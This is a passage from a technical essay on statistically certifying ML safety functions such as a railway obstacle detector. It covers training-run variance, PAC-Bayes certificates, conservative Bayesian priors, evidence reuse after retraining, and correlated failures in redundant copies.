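The standard errors in the table are also accurate only if the pilot runs showed the full spread. Suppose that 2% of runs collapse and then miss half of all obstacles. The collapsed runs alone add one percentage point to the procedure failure rate and raise τ to about 7 points. But 20 pilot runs have a 67% chance of including no collapsed run, and the developer would then see a small spread and think the procedure reliable. The developer would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse.

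A total collapse is easy to detect in the model it affects. A detector that misses half of all obstacles has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a test with ten obstacles. A short test of every new model therefore covers the failures that a study of the procedure is most likely to miss. The test doesn't help when a run has failed to learn one rare situation, such as a person lying between the rails, because ten ordinary obstacles will hardly ever include that situation. The developer can add a targeted test of every new model for known situations of this kind.

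Developers can also make bad runs rarer. Dodge and colleagues found that they could often recognise weak runs early in training, and recommended stopping them to save computing time. If the developer writes such a rule down beforehand and a program applies it, the rule becomes part of the procedure that the assessor accepts. If engineers decide case by case which runs look promising, the 59 passing runs are a selected sample, and the calculation no longer holds.

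### A proof for idealised training

Training dozens of models is expensive, so a mathematical proof about the training procedure would be attractive. *Avoiding unsafe sets when training with Langevin Dynamics* (Oberman, 2026) bounds the probability that a model's parameters are in a failure region at a given time during training. For the obstacle detector, this region could contain all parameter values with a p(h) above 1%. The probability would then be the share of runs that are bad at that time.

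The proof replaces stochastic gradient descent with a continuous process called Langevin dynamics:

change in Q = −(gradient of J) × dt + σ × dW

Q stands for the parameters, J for the loss, dt for a short time step and dW for random noise. After a long time, the probability density at Q is proportional to exp(−2J(Q)/σ²), so parameters with a high loss are rare. Let π(A) be the long-run probability of the failure region A. Oberman proves that at any time t

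probability of being in A ≤ π(A) + √(χ² × π(A)) × e^(−mt)

The number χ² measures how far the distribution of starting values is from the long-run distribution, and m is the smallest curvature of the loss. The probability is at most twice π(A) after a waiting time proportional to the number of parameters.

The wait is necessary because training can pass through the failure region on its way to a safe minimum. In Oberman's example, the loss is Q²/2 with a single parameter, training starts at Q = 10, and the failure region runs from 4 to 6. The long-run probability of being in that region is about 3 in 100,000. But at time 0.69 the parameter is distributed around 5, and a developer who stopped training then would have a 75% chance of getting a bad model. Oberman can rule this out if the starting distribution is nowhere more than M times as dense as the long-run one, because the probability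 of being in the failure region then never exceeds M times its long-run value, π(A).

The theorem rests on strong assumptions, as Oberman acknowledges. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single minimum, whereas a neural network's loss has many minima. Oberman therefore regards the result as a model of fine-tuning or of late training near one minimum, although the bound over time also holds for some non-convex losses. The noise must also be equally strong in every direction, unlike the noise from random batches.

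The most important assumption for safety is that unsafe parameters have a visibly higher loss. Oberman notes that a deceptive model with a low loss violates this assumption. A detector that recognises only people in reflective vests also violates it if everyone in its training images wore one.

Oberman also derives an upper bound on π(A) that shrinks exponentially as the number of parameters grows, and gives regions defined by a few parameters as a case where this happens. But the probability of such a region does not always shrink. Suppose J is half the sum of the squared parameters and σ² = 2, so that in the long run each parameter follows an independent standard normal distribution. The probability that the first parameter exceeds 3 is then 0.13%, whether the model has one parameter or a million. This is consistent with the theorem, which has a condition on the region's volume that this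 region does not meet. A developer therefore could not cite a network's size alone as evidence that bad runs are rare. The paper does not apply the bound to any real network, and doing so would require knowing the shape of the failure region.

### Certificates from the training data

Generalisation bounds take a different approach and limit the error rate on new data using the error rate on the training data. The tightest ones for neural networks are mostly of the PAC-Bayes type (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The developer chooses a probability distribution over models before seeing the data, called the prior. Training produces another distribution, such as the trained weights with some random noise added. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, state the standard bound,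 which holds with probability 1 − δ:

a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) ≤ (KL + ln(2√n/δ))/n

For models drawn from the distribution after training, a is the average error rate on the n examples and b is the average error rate on new data. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved that distribution from the prior. Fitting the data closely lowers a but usually raises KL.

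This average covers the models obtained by adding noise to one set of trained weights. It is not the procedure failure rate, because it leaves out the models that other runs would produce. It is p(h) only if the operator installs a network that draws new weights for every input.

*Some theoretical improvements* also shows how loose the bounds are when the prior does not depend on the data. The best certified limits were 31.5% for MNIST (handwritten digits) and 73.8% for CIFAR-10. Developers get much tighter limits by training the prior on part of the data, as in *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* (2020). García-Pérez and colleagues object that on harder tasks such as CIFAR-10, this method amounts to an ordinary split into training and test data, with more complicated mathematics.

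Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, set an upper limit on the error rate of a single fixed network without using PAC-Bayes. They train five other networks, each with a fifth of the data left out, and pair each with a simple classifier that gives an image the most common label among its nearest neighbours in that network's last hidden layer. The limit on the fixed network's error rate is the sum of three limits: one on the simple classifier's error rate, one on how often it disagrees with its own network, and one on how often that network disagrees with the fixed one.

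| Task | Source | Test error | Certified limit | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* | 1% | 1.5% | weights drawn at random |
| MNIST | Göring and colleagues | 0.6% | 2.6% | one fixed network |
| CIFAR-10 | *Tighter risk certificates for neural networks* | 14.6% | 18% | weights drawn at random |
| CIFAR-10 | Göring and colleagues | 4.3% | 12.4% | one fixed network |

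A direct test gives a tighter limit than the 12.4% in the last row. Göring and colleagues used the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images without their labels to measure how often the networks disagree. If the labels are used too, an error rate of 4.3% on those images gives an upper limit of less than 4.7% at 95% frequentist confidence. Their three-part sum is more useful for finding out why a network generalises badly. The sum also treats the random choices in training as fixed, so it does not describe other runs.

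Another version of PAC-Bayes applies to the deployed model itself. Its prior halves a model's probability for each additional bit needed to describe it, so KL is at most the description length in bits times ln 2, plus a small correction. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) applies this to language models that judge whether another model's answers are safe. The method starts from an existing judge and learns only a few numbers per layer. In one case, the whole change to an eight-billion-parameter model takes 80 bits to describe. With about 300,000 labelled answers, the method certifies error rates of at most 16.9% to 22.6%, depending on the judge. A standard fine-tuning method needs between 0.8 and 28 million bits and gives no useful limit, although its judges make fewer errors on test data.

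These certificates remain valid if the developer chooses among models after seeing the data. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same point about models trained by reinforcement learning: the bound depends on the chosen model's prior probability and its performance, not on how the developer found it. Lamb and colleagues add log₂K bits, rounded up, for a choice among K configurations, so choosing among 20 adds five bits. The stricter acceptance test uses essentially the same correction. Giving each of 20 candidates a prior probability of 1/20 adds ln 20 to the numerator, which raises the number of demands from 59 to 117.

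*Requential Coding* (2026) describes language models through data that they generate themselves, and its limits improve as the models grow, given the same amount of training text. But these limits apply to a model's average performance at predicting text, and a developer cannot convert them into a failure rate per demand.

For a safety function, the main advantage of such certificates is that developers can use every labelled example for training and still obtain an upper limit on the error rate. When examples are few, however, this limit is much higher than one obtained by testing on new examples. The smallest data set that Lamb and colleagues use has 792 examples. With an 80-bit description, the lowest limit their formula could give on it is 8.4%, even for a judge that made no errors. A judge that classified 792 new examples without an error would have an upper limit of 0.4%.

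## Prior evidence and what survives retraining

A failure-free test of 2,995 demands supports a limit of one failure in 1,000, whatever the assessor knew beforehand. But the assessor usually knows something, such as how other runs of the same procedure turned out or how the model now in service has performed. In a Bayesian assessment, the assessor expresses this knowledge before the test as a probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, called the prior. If the model then passes n independent demands, the assessor applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the weight of each possible failure rate p by the probability of that result, (1 − p)ⁿ, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1.

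Bayesian confidence in a limit on a model's failure rate is the total probability assigned to failure rates within that limit. Unlike frequentist confidence, it is the probability that the model itself meets the limit.

### Why a complete prior is hard to defend

Suppose that two assessors each give 80% weight to a failure rate of one in 10,000. For the remaining 20%, the first assumes a rate of one in 100 and the second a rate just over one in 1,000. The detector then handles 500 demands without failing. A detector that fails once in 100 demands would have only a 0.7% chance of doing this, so the first assessor now has 99.8% Bayesian confidence that the failure rate is no more than one in 1,000. A detector that fails about once in 1,000 demands would have a 61% chance, so the second assessor has 86% confidence in the same limit.

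The test cannot settle which of them is right, because it produced no failures. With many failures, the data would outweigh almost any reasonable prior. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, warn that assessors often choose a distribution because it is mathematically convenient. Such a choice adds assumptions nobody has justified, and with few or no failures the conclusion depends heavily on them.

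### The worst prior that fits the evidence

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced a more cautious method, conservative Bayesian inference, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considers every prior consistent with them, and reports the lowest confidence that any of these priors gives.

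With a single belief, the worst prior is easy to find. Suppose the assessor has prior confidence θ that p(h) is at most ε, and wants to show that it is at most a looser limit p₀. A clean test does least for this claim if good models are as likely as possible to fail it and bad models are as likely as possible to pass. In the worst prior, all the good models therefore have a failure rate of exactly ε, and all the bad ones have a rate just above p₀. After n failure-free demands, the Bayesian confidence is

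C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p₀)ⁿ]

Setting C to 0.95 and solving for n gives

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / ln[(1 − ε)/(1 − p₀)]

For θ = 0.8, ε = 1/10,000 and p₀ = 1/1,000, this is ln(4.75)/0.0009005, or 1,731 demands after rounding up. Other values of θ give very different results:

| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 1 in 10,000 | Failure-free demands for 95% Bayesian confidence in 1 in 1,000 |
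|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,270 |
| 0.6 | 2,820 |
| 0.8 | 1,731 |
| 0.9 | 830 |
| 0.95 | 0 |

If θ is below about 0.56, the assessor needs more than the 2,995 demands that the frequentist test requires. The two kinds of confidence mean different things, so this comparison only shows how much testing each decision rule requires.

Zhao and colleagues made the same comparison for self-driving cars. The frequentist calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that a car causes no more fatal accidents per mile than human drivers. An assessor who starts out 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human needs 69 million miles, while one who starts out only 10% confident needs 476 million.

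No amount of testing can support a limit stricter than ε in this way, because the worst prior includes no model with a failure rate below ε. An assessor who wants a stricter limit must defend a belief about failure rates below ε.

Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the worst prior is the most critical reading of the evidence that the assessor's stated beliefs permit. It does not describe what the assessor thinks, and it is the worst for only one particular claim. An assessor who wants the probability that the next 1,000 demands pass without a failure has to find a different worst prior.

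### What could justify a prior confidence of 0.8

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proposes starting from the record of similar systems. The assessor estimates what share of those developed and verified in a similar way later proved as good as their developers intended, then lowers the figure to allow for gaps in the records. For cars, the paper also relies on simple safety subsystems that contain no machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods, so an obstacle detector without such a backup needs other evidence.

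Other runs of the same training procedure are an obvious candidate for prior evidence. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar idea that the nuclear industry has used. A two-stage model treats each system's failure rate as a draw from a common distribution, and the assessor infers the shape of that distribution from the records of older systems. Littlewood and colleagues see drawbacks in that real systems are often not similar enough and the assessor needs another prior, for the shape of the distribution.

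Training runs largely avoid the problem of similarity because the same procedure produces them all, but the problem of the extra prior remains. Suppose that three earlier runs were all good, meaning that each had a failure rate of at most one in 10,000. If every share of good runs was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the next run is good is (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 0.8. But no evidence supports that starting assumption. Without it, three good runs out of three show only that at least 37% of runs are good, with 95% frequentist confidence. Showing with the same confidence that at least 80% are good takes 14 runs, all of them good.

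The developer also has to show that each of those runs is good, which takes about 30,000 failure-free demands at 95% frequentist confidence. All the runs could be tested on the same demands, but even one set is about 24 times as large as the 1,264 demands that the prior saves, so the effort is worthwhile only for a developer who retrains often.

A study of the average μ and the between-run standard deviation τ can be cheaper. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + k²) of all runs have a failure rate more than k standard deviations above the average, whatever the shape of the distribution. With k = 2, that is one run in five, so at least 80% of runs have

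p(h) ≤ μ + 2τ

Suppose μ is 0.1% and τ is 0.05 percentage points for the obstacle detector, which has a 1% target. The assessor then has a prior confidence of 0.8 that the failure rate is at most 0.2%, and 194 failure-free obstacles are enough for 95% Bayesian confidence in the target, compared with 299 in the frequentist test. Other runs can therefore justify the prior confidence of 0.8, provided that the developer has measured μ and τ well enough to account for rare bad runs and has not handpicked the new model's seed.

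### A failure that confidence cannot survive

The effect of an obstacle detector's failure on an assessor's confidence can depend on how much detail the records contain. Salako and Muhammad (2026) analysed this in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. Their example is a classifier that monitors a self-driving car and can raise false alarms or miss obstacles. Before the test, the assessor is 90% confident that the classifier's total error rate is at most about one in 10 billion. A long error-free record raises the Bayesian confidence in the required limit to 95% before the classifier makes one error.

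If the records show only that an error occurred, a finite number of further successes restores the 95%. But if they show that the error was a miss, conservative confidence can fall to zero and stay there. The assessor's belief limits only the total error rate, so it allows a prior in which a good classifier makes false alarms but never misses. Under that prior, a single miss proves that the classifier is bad, and no later success can raise the probability that it is good above zero.

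To avoid this, the assessor must be able to defend a minimum rate for each kind of error, even a tiny one. With minimum rates of 10⁻¹⁵, recovery is possible but slow. After about 9 × 10¹¹ successes and one error, the classifier needs about 10¹³ more successes, roughly 1,000 times as many as when the records omit the type of error. Leaving out detail can make an assessment look better even though each calculation is conservative. When the type is unknown, the assessor can instead calculate the confidence for every possible combination of types and use the lowest, which is safe because of an inequality that Salako and Muhammad derive.

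For a train, the problem remains even if the assessor counts misses separately from false alarms. If the assessor also divides the misses by kind of obstacle, a prior that limits only the total miss rate still allows a good detector that never misses a fallen tree, so one missed tree would reduce the confidence to zero.

### Clean tests that lower confidence

A test can also mislead because its demands resemble one another. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) allow each outcome to depend on the previous one. If the outcomes are perfectly correlated, a model fails either every demand in the test or none. A bad model with a failure rate just over one in 1,000 would then have a 99.9% chance of passing a test of any length.

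In the example with θ = 0.8, suppose the assessor gives this possibility a weight of 1%, taken from the 20% for bad models. The worst-case confidence becomes

C = 0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.8 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.19 × 0.999ⁿ + 0.01 × 0.999)

| Failure-free demands | Bayesian confidence if the demands are certainly independent | Bayesian confidence with 1% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,731 | 95.0% | 93.9% |
| 5,000 | 99.7% | 97.7% |
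| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 35% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.4% |

The confidence rises at first and then falls sharply. A good detector in the worst prior fails once in 10,000 demands, so it should have failed about five times in 50,000. A record of 50,000 demands without a failure is better explained by a test that could not reveal failures, for example because every obstacle was easy or the people checking the results missed the errors. In an example from Salako and Zhao, 100,000 tests without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of 4.7 in 100,000, with 99% confidence, if the tests are independent. A 0.35% doubt that they are independent raises that limit to one in ten.

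The collapse does not occur if the assessor can defend some confidence that the system has no faults. Such confidence may be reasonable for a simple shutdown system in a nuclear power station, but hardly for a neural network. A few failures can also help, because they show that the outcomes are not perfectly correlated. Confidence can then grow again as successes accumulate. A tester who doubts independence gains more by spreading the obstacles over many days and places than by adding more obstacles under the same conditions.

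### No worse than the existing system

Retraining creates a new model with a new failure rate, so Salako and Muhammad limit their results to the time between significant updates, which include further training. But discarding years of good experience would be wasteful if there is reason to think the new model is at least as good as the old one.

Regulators already accept arguments of this kind. In the United States, the maker of a new medical device can get simplified approval by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to its predecessor. Littlewood and colleagues express the argument as a probability:

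φ = probability that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's

Even a high φ gives little assurance without a test of the new system. If the old system is known to fail once in 1,000 demands and φ is 0.9, the new one might fail every time in the remaining 10% of cases. Its expected failure rate could then be as high as 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1, or about 10%. A test of 1,000 demands without failure rules out this extreme possibility and lowers the worst-case expected failure rate to about 0.104%, even if the assessor is only 99% confident that the old system's rate was at most one in 1,000.

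An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might use the distribution of the old system's failure rate as the prior for the new one. Littlewood and colleagues also warn that this can be too optimistic. Suppose the old system's failure rate has a 90% probability of being one in 10,000 and a 10% probability of being one in 10. After 100 failure-free demands on the new system, this prior gives an expected failure rate of about one in 10,000, because a system that fails one time in 10 would almost never complete 100 demands without a failure.

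But suppose the new failure rate is 1% whenever the old one is 10%. The new system is certainly no worse than the old one, yet the bad version now has a 37% chance of passing the test. The expected failure rate after a pass is 4.9 in 10,000, almost five times as high, because an improvement can let a system pass a test it would have failed while leaving it still not good enough.

### What a clean record is worth after a change

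Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) extended the argument to confidence in a limit in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*. Their formulas apply to a new system in the same environment and to the same system in a new environment. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies the approach to a self-driving car whose software stays the same as the season changes from winter to summer.

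In their example, difficult combinations of weather, light and traffic make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones, so they set φ to 0.9. They also assume 80% confidence, for each season, that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios, and they seek confidence that it fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. They report that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

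The reason for this poor exchange rate is visible in the worst prior that fits these beliefs. It has four cases:

| Prior weight | Winter failure rate | Summer failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 0 | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | just over 1 in 1,000 | just over 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |

After 1,000 clean winter scenarios, the fourth case is impossible and the third has lost 63% of its weight. The second case, in which the car is perfect in winter and inadequate in summer, predicts exactly this record, so only summer driving can provide evidence against that case.

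This prior makes 1,000 winter scenarios worth about 163 summer ones, more than the reported 120. It gives a confidence of 0.847 after 1,000 winter and 200 summer scenarios. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report 0.899, which is therefore too high to be a guaranteed minimum under their stated beliefs. A longer winter record helps little. Its value peaks at the equivalent of about 260 summer scenarios, after about 2,200 winter ones, and then declines because a car that is perfect in winter best explains a very long clean record.

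The mathematics also applies to a detector that a railway retrains for the same line, but the reason for setting φ to 0.9 does not. An unchanged car fails in the same scenarios and only their frequencies change, so weather statistics are relevant evidence. But retraining can change the model's response to any input. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave changes to the system itself for future work.

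### Changing only the seed

The case for "no worse" is weakest when the developer changes nothing but the seed. The old and new models are then two draws from the same procedure. Before anyone tests them, exchanging their labels makes no difference, so

P(new model is better) = P(old model is better)

If the two failure rates are never equal, both probabilities are 0.5, and so is φ. A good record for the old model lowers φ further, because it suggests that the old model is better than training usually produces. Suppose training is equally likely to produce a detector that misses 0.1% of obstacles or one that misses 3%. The new model is then no worse than the old one with probability 0.75, counting ties. Once the old model has found 300 obstacles out of 300, it almost certainly has the 0.1% miss rate, and φ falls to 0.5.

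With φ = 0.5, the formulas of Salako and colleagues give no credit for the old record. The same is true for any φ between 0.2 and 0.8 if prior confidence in each model is 0.8. An assessor who includes 1,000 clean demands from the old model would need 2,161 from the new one to reach 95% Bayesian confidence in a limit of one failure in 1,000 demands, compared with 1,731 if the assessor ignored the old model. Including the old record increases the number needed because the stated beliefs allow for an excellent old model and an inadequate new one, and the clean record makes that combination more likely.

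Two runs of one procedure have more in common than φ = 0.5 expresses, since their failure rates come from the same distribution. If the between-run variance is small, the developer can argue that the new model is about as good as the old one. The difference between two independent failure rates has a variance of 2τ², so by Cantelli's inequality the new model's rate exceeds the old one's by more than d with a probability of at most

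2τ² / (2τ² + d²)

For τ = 0.05 percentage points and d = 0.31 points, this is just under 5%. If the old detector has found 498 obstacles without a miss, its failure rate is at most 0.6% with 95% frequentist confidence. The new detector's rate is then at most 0.91%, with a combined error probability of no more than 10%. The developer has met the 1% target without testing on new obstacles, but at a lower level of confidence. This works only if τ covers everything that changed, and a τ from runs on fixed data does not cover the effect of another month of images.

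### Errors that the old model did not make

Retraining introduces new errors even when the failure rate stays the same. For an input x, the probability that one run is right and an independent second run is wrong is r(x)(1 − r(x)). The average of this probability over the inputs is the expected share of cases that change from right to wrong when the seed changes.

In Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks trained for 64 epochs, independent errors accounted for a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points on 10,000 images, which corresponds to an average r(x)(1 − r(x)) of 2.1%. Replacing one network with another run therefore introduces errors on about 210 images that the first classified correctly and corrects errors on about 210 others. The error rate stays the same, but since a typical network makes about 558 errors, 38% of the new network's errors are new. For a two-class detector from a calibrated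 procedure, the average of r(x)(1 − r(x)) is half the error rate, so half of the errors would be new.

Correcting conventional software can also introduce faults. Salako and colleagues would limit φ according to how often similar corrections have made reliability worse. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 0.5 as a cautious value for φ, since programmers improve a program more often than they damage it. A programmer can usually leave most of the code untouched, whereas ordinary retraining can change every weight. A detector retrained with added images of fallen trees may find the trees but miss people it used to find.

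The developer can look for such losses by testing both models on the same obstacles. Suppose the old detector misses 10 of 1,000 and the new one misses 4, of which 3 are the same. The new detector then finds seven obstacles that the old one missed and misses one that the old one found. If the two were equally good, each of these eight differences would be equally likely to favour either detector, and a result at least this favourable to the new one would occur only 3.5% of the time, which is fair evidence of an improvement. However, the new detector meets the 1% target without any comparison, because four misses in 1,000 give an upper limit of 0.92% on its failure rate with 95% frequentist confidence.

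A developer can also design a change so that the new system is almost certainly no worse than the old one. Salako and colleagues place very high confidence in a change that only adds an independent safety monitor, because the extended system can then fail only where the old one did. A railway could similarly keep the old detector running beside the new one and brake if either reports an obstacle. The old detector would have missed any obstacle that the pair misses, so its record supports the same limit on missed obstacles for the pair. However, the train would also brake for false alarms from either detector.

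## Using several independently trained copies

An old detector running beside its successor is an example of redundancy, in which several components do the same job so that one can cover for another's failure. A railway could also run the same training procedure twice and install both models, with the train braking when either reports an obstacle. If each copy misses one obstacle in 1,000 and the copies fail independently, the miss rates can be multiplied, and both will miss the same obstacle one time in a million. If their failures are not independent, multiplying the rates gives the wrong answer.

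### Why copies fail on the same demands

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, worked out the general case. They wrote about programs from separate programming teams, which they treated as a random sample from a large population. Their central quantity is the share of that population whose programs fail on an input x. For training runs, this is r(x). Two runs drawn independently both fail on x with probability r(x)², so over the operational profile

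probability that both fail = average of r(x)² = (procedure failure rate)² + variance of r(x)

This is the variance of r(x) across demands, not the between-run variance of p(h).

Suppose that 1% of demands are difficult, with r(x) = 0.1, and that no run fails on the rest. One copy then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 of demands, or one in 1,000. Two copies fail together on 0.01 × 0.1² of demands, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as independence predicts. If the first copy has failed, the demand must be difficult, so the second copy fails with probability 10% instead of 0.1%.

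The copies fail independently only if r(x), the probability that a copy fails on demand x, is the same for practically every demand, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely. In one of their hypothetical populations, a single version fails about twice in 10,000 demands, and even on the hardest demands only 10% of versions fail. A majority vote among five versions reduces the failure rate by about two orders of magnitude, compared with more than five if failures were independent. Getting the failure rate below one in a billion takes 17 versions, whereas five would be enough if failures were independent.

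Majority voting can increase the chance of missing an obstacle. If three in four training runs produce a copy that misses a fallen tree in fog, a majority of three copies misses it with probability 3 × 0.75² − 2 × 0.75³, or 84%, compared with 75% for a single copy. If the train brakes when any of the three copies detects an obstacle, it fails to brake for the tree 42% of the time.

The formula gives an average over all possible pairs, and the pair on the train may differ from that average. The scattered and concentrated procedures described earlier both have r(x) = 0.1 for every input, so on average their pairs fail together on 1% of demands. Nearly every pair from the scattered procedure fails together at about that rate, whereas with the concentrated procedure, both copies fail on every demand in one pair out of 100 and never fail together in the rest.

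An assessor does not need to assume that the two copies fail independently if the frozen pair is tested as one system, counting only the obstacles that both copies miss. If the pair misses none of 299 obstacles, it meets the 1% limit with 95% frequentist confidence. Separate tests of the copies show only that the pair misses no more than the better copy does, and the assessor cannot multiply the limits for the two copies to get a limit for the pair.

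### An experiment with 27 programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a conventional program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more. Six never failed on the million tests, and the worst failed on just under 1%. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent.

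In their published counts, the average program failed 702 times in the million tests, and the average pair failed together 13 times. Adding a second program therefore reduced failures by a factor of 54, which is useful but far less than the factor of about 1,900 expected if the programs had failed independently.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of limited numerical precision. Programs from different universities also failed together. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

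Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. The 48 programs that passed the entry test produced 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. A majority vote among three programs reduced the average from 387 failures per million tests to 131. In 68% of trios the vote never failed, but the remaining trios averaged about 416 failures, more than the average single program. Programs written in different languages and by different agents also shared failures. Ron and colleagues trace many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

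### Deliberately different methods

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions that developers produce by different methods, A and B. Each method has its own r(x), and

probability that both fail = rate of A × rate of B + covariance of r_A(x) and r_B(x)

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. It is negative when the demands that are difficult for A tend to be easy for B, and the two then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

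Suppose a camera detector has r(x) = 0.1 on 1% of demands, mostly at night, and a lidar detector has r(x) = 0.1 on a different 1%, mostly in heavy rain. If neither fails elsewhere, they never fail together. But if half of the difficult demands are the same for both, they fail together once in 20,000 demands, 50 times as often as independence predicts. The developer therefore has to find out how much the difficult demands overlap.

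On average, a copy from method A and a copy from method B fail together no more often than the mean of the rates for two A copies and two B copies, because r_A(x)r_B(x) never exceeds the average of r_A(x)² and r_B(x)². If B is much worse than A, however, two copies of A may be the better choice.

Later development can reduce the advantage. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. The same could happen if developers add every missed obstacle to the training data of both detectors.

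Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, review how industry has used design diversity. Airbus put differently written programs in the flight controls of its A320, A330 and A340 families. Boeing decided against this for the 777 because it would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps them find mistakes in the requirements. The review also describes diversity as insurance against an unusually bad version. This applies to training too, since if 2% of runs collapse, both independently trained copies collapse in only one pair in 2,500.

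### Estimating errors without labels

A second copy can also help an assessor to measure failures. When two copies give different answers to a question with one correct answer, at least one of them is wrong, so

p(h₁) + p(h₂) ≥ disagreement rate

if p(h) counts every kind of error. If two detectors disagree on 3% of images, at least one of them is wrong on 1.5% or more, and nobody has to label an image to establish this. Disagreement gives no corresponding upper limit, because copies that make exactly the same errors never disagree.

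The disagreement rate is often close to the error rate of a single model. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, observed that two classifiers trained on separate data agree with each other about as often as each agrees with the correct label. This is surprising because two classifiers that each have a 10% error rate could disagree on 0% to 20% of inputs.

*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found nearly the same relationship for networks that share their training data. Networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images had an average error rate of 33.7%, and pairs that differed only in their starting weights disagreed on 30.7% of the test images. The paper proves that the two rates are equal on average if the training procedure is calibrated, the same property that explains the noise in test scores.

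The method is attractive for a railway, which can collect unlabelled recordings far more cheaply than labelled ones. But the same equality limits how much a second copy can improve safety.

### Half of the errors remain

With two classes, such as "obstacle" and "clear track", two copies disagree on x exactly when one is right and the other wrong. This has probability 2r(x)(1 − r(x)), so

disagreement rate = 2 × (average of r(x) − average of r(x)²)

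If the disagreement rate equals the error rate, which is the average of r(x), the equation gives

average of r(x)² = error rate / 2

Both copies are therefore wrong together half as often as a single copy is wrong. If each copy has an error rate of 1%, both are wrong on 0.5% of inputs, compared with 0.01% if their errors were independent. Half is roughly the best case when only the seed differs. In most of Jiang and colleagues' experiments with such copies, the error rate was between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate. In a two-class task, comparing two copies would then leave 50% to 62% of each copy's errors undetected.

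This is much worse than the tenfold reduction in the example with r(x) = 0.1, because calibration implies that there are inputs that most runs misclassify. Suppose 10% of runs label each of 10,000 images "obstacle". If the procedure is calibrated, 1,000 of the images show an obstacle, and 90% of runs miss it. The other 9,000 show a clear track, and 10% of runs raise a false alarm on each.

| | One copy | Both copies wrong |
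|---|---|---|
| Missed obstacles | 900 | 810 |
| False alarms | 900 | 90 |
| All errors | 1,800 | 900 |

The total halves, but the second copy catches only a tenth of the misses in this group. In the opposite group, where 90% of runs label the images "obstacle", it catches nine-tenths of the misses. The developer therefore has to measure shared misses separately from shared false alarms.

A majority vote over more copies is still subject to the limit. Under calibration, among images that a share q of runs label "obstacle", even a vote of all possible runs is wrong on a share q or 1 − q, whichever is smaller. A single run is wrong on a share 2q(1 − q), which is at most twice as much, so a majority vote leaves at least half of a single run's errors. In Jordan's ten-class experiment with networks trained without augmentation, a large ensemble (a group of networks whose outputs the developer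 combines) raised accuracy from 87.5% to 91.2%, removing about 30% of the errors.

Halving the misses would still help a developer pass an acceptance test. If each copy misses 0.5% of obstacles, a pair that misses half as many raises the chance of passing the 299-obstacle test from 22% to 47%. A pair whose misses were independent would pass 99% of the time. Using a pair also makes the train brake more often. If each copy raises false alarms on 1% of clear-track images and half of these are shared, a train that brakes for either copy brakes for 1.5% of such images.

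### When conditions change

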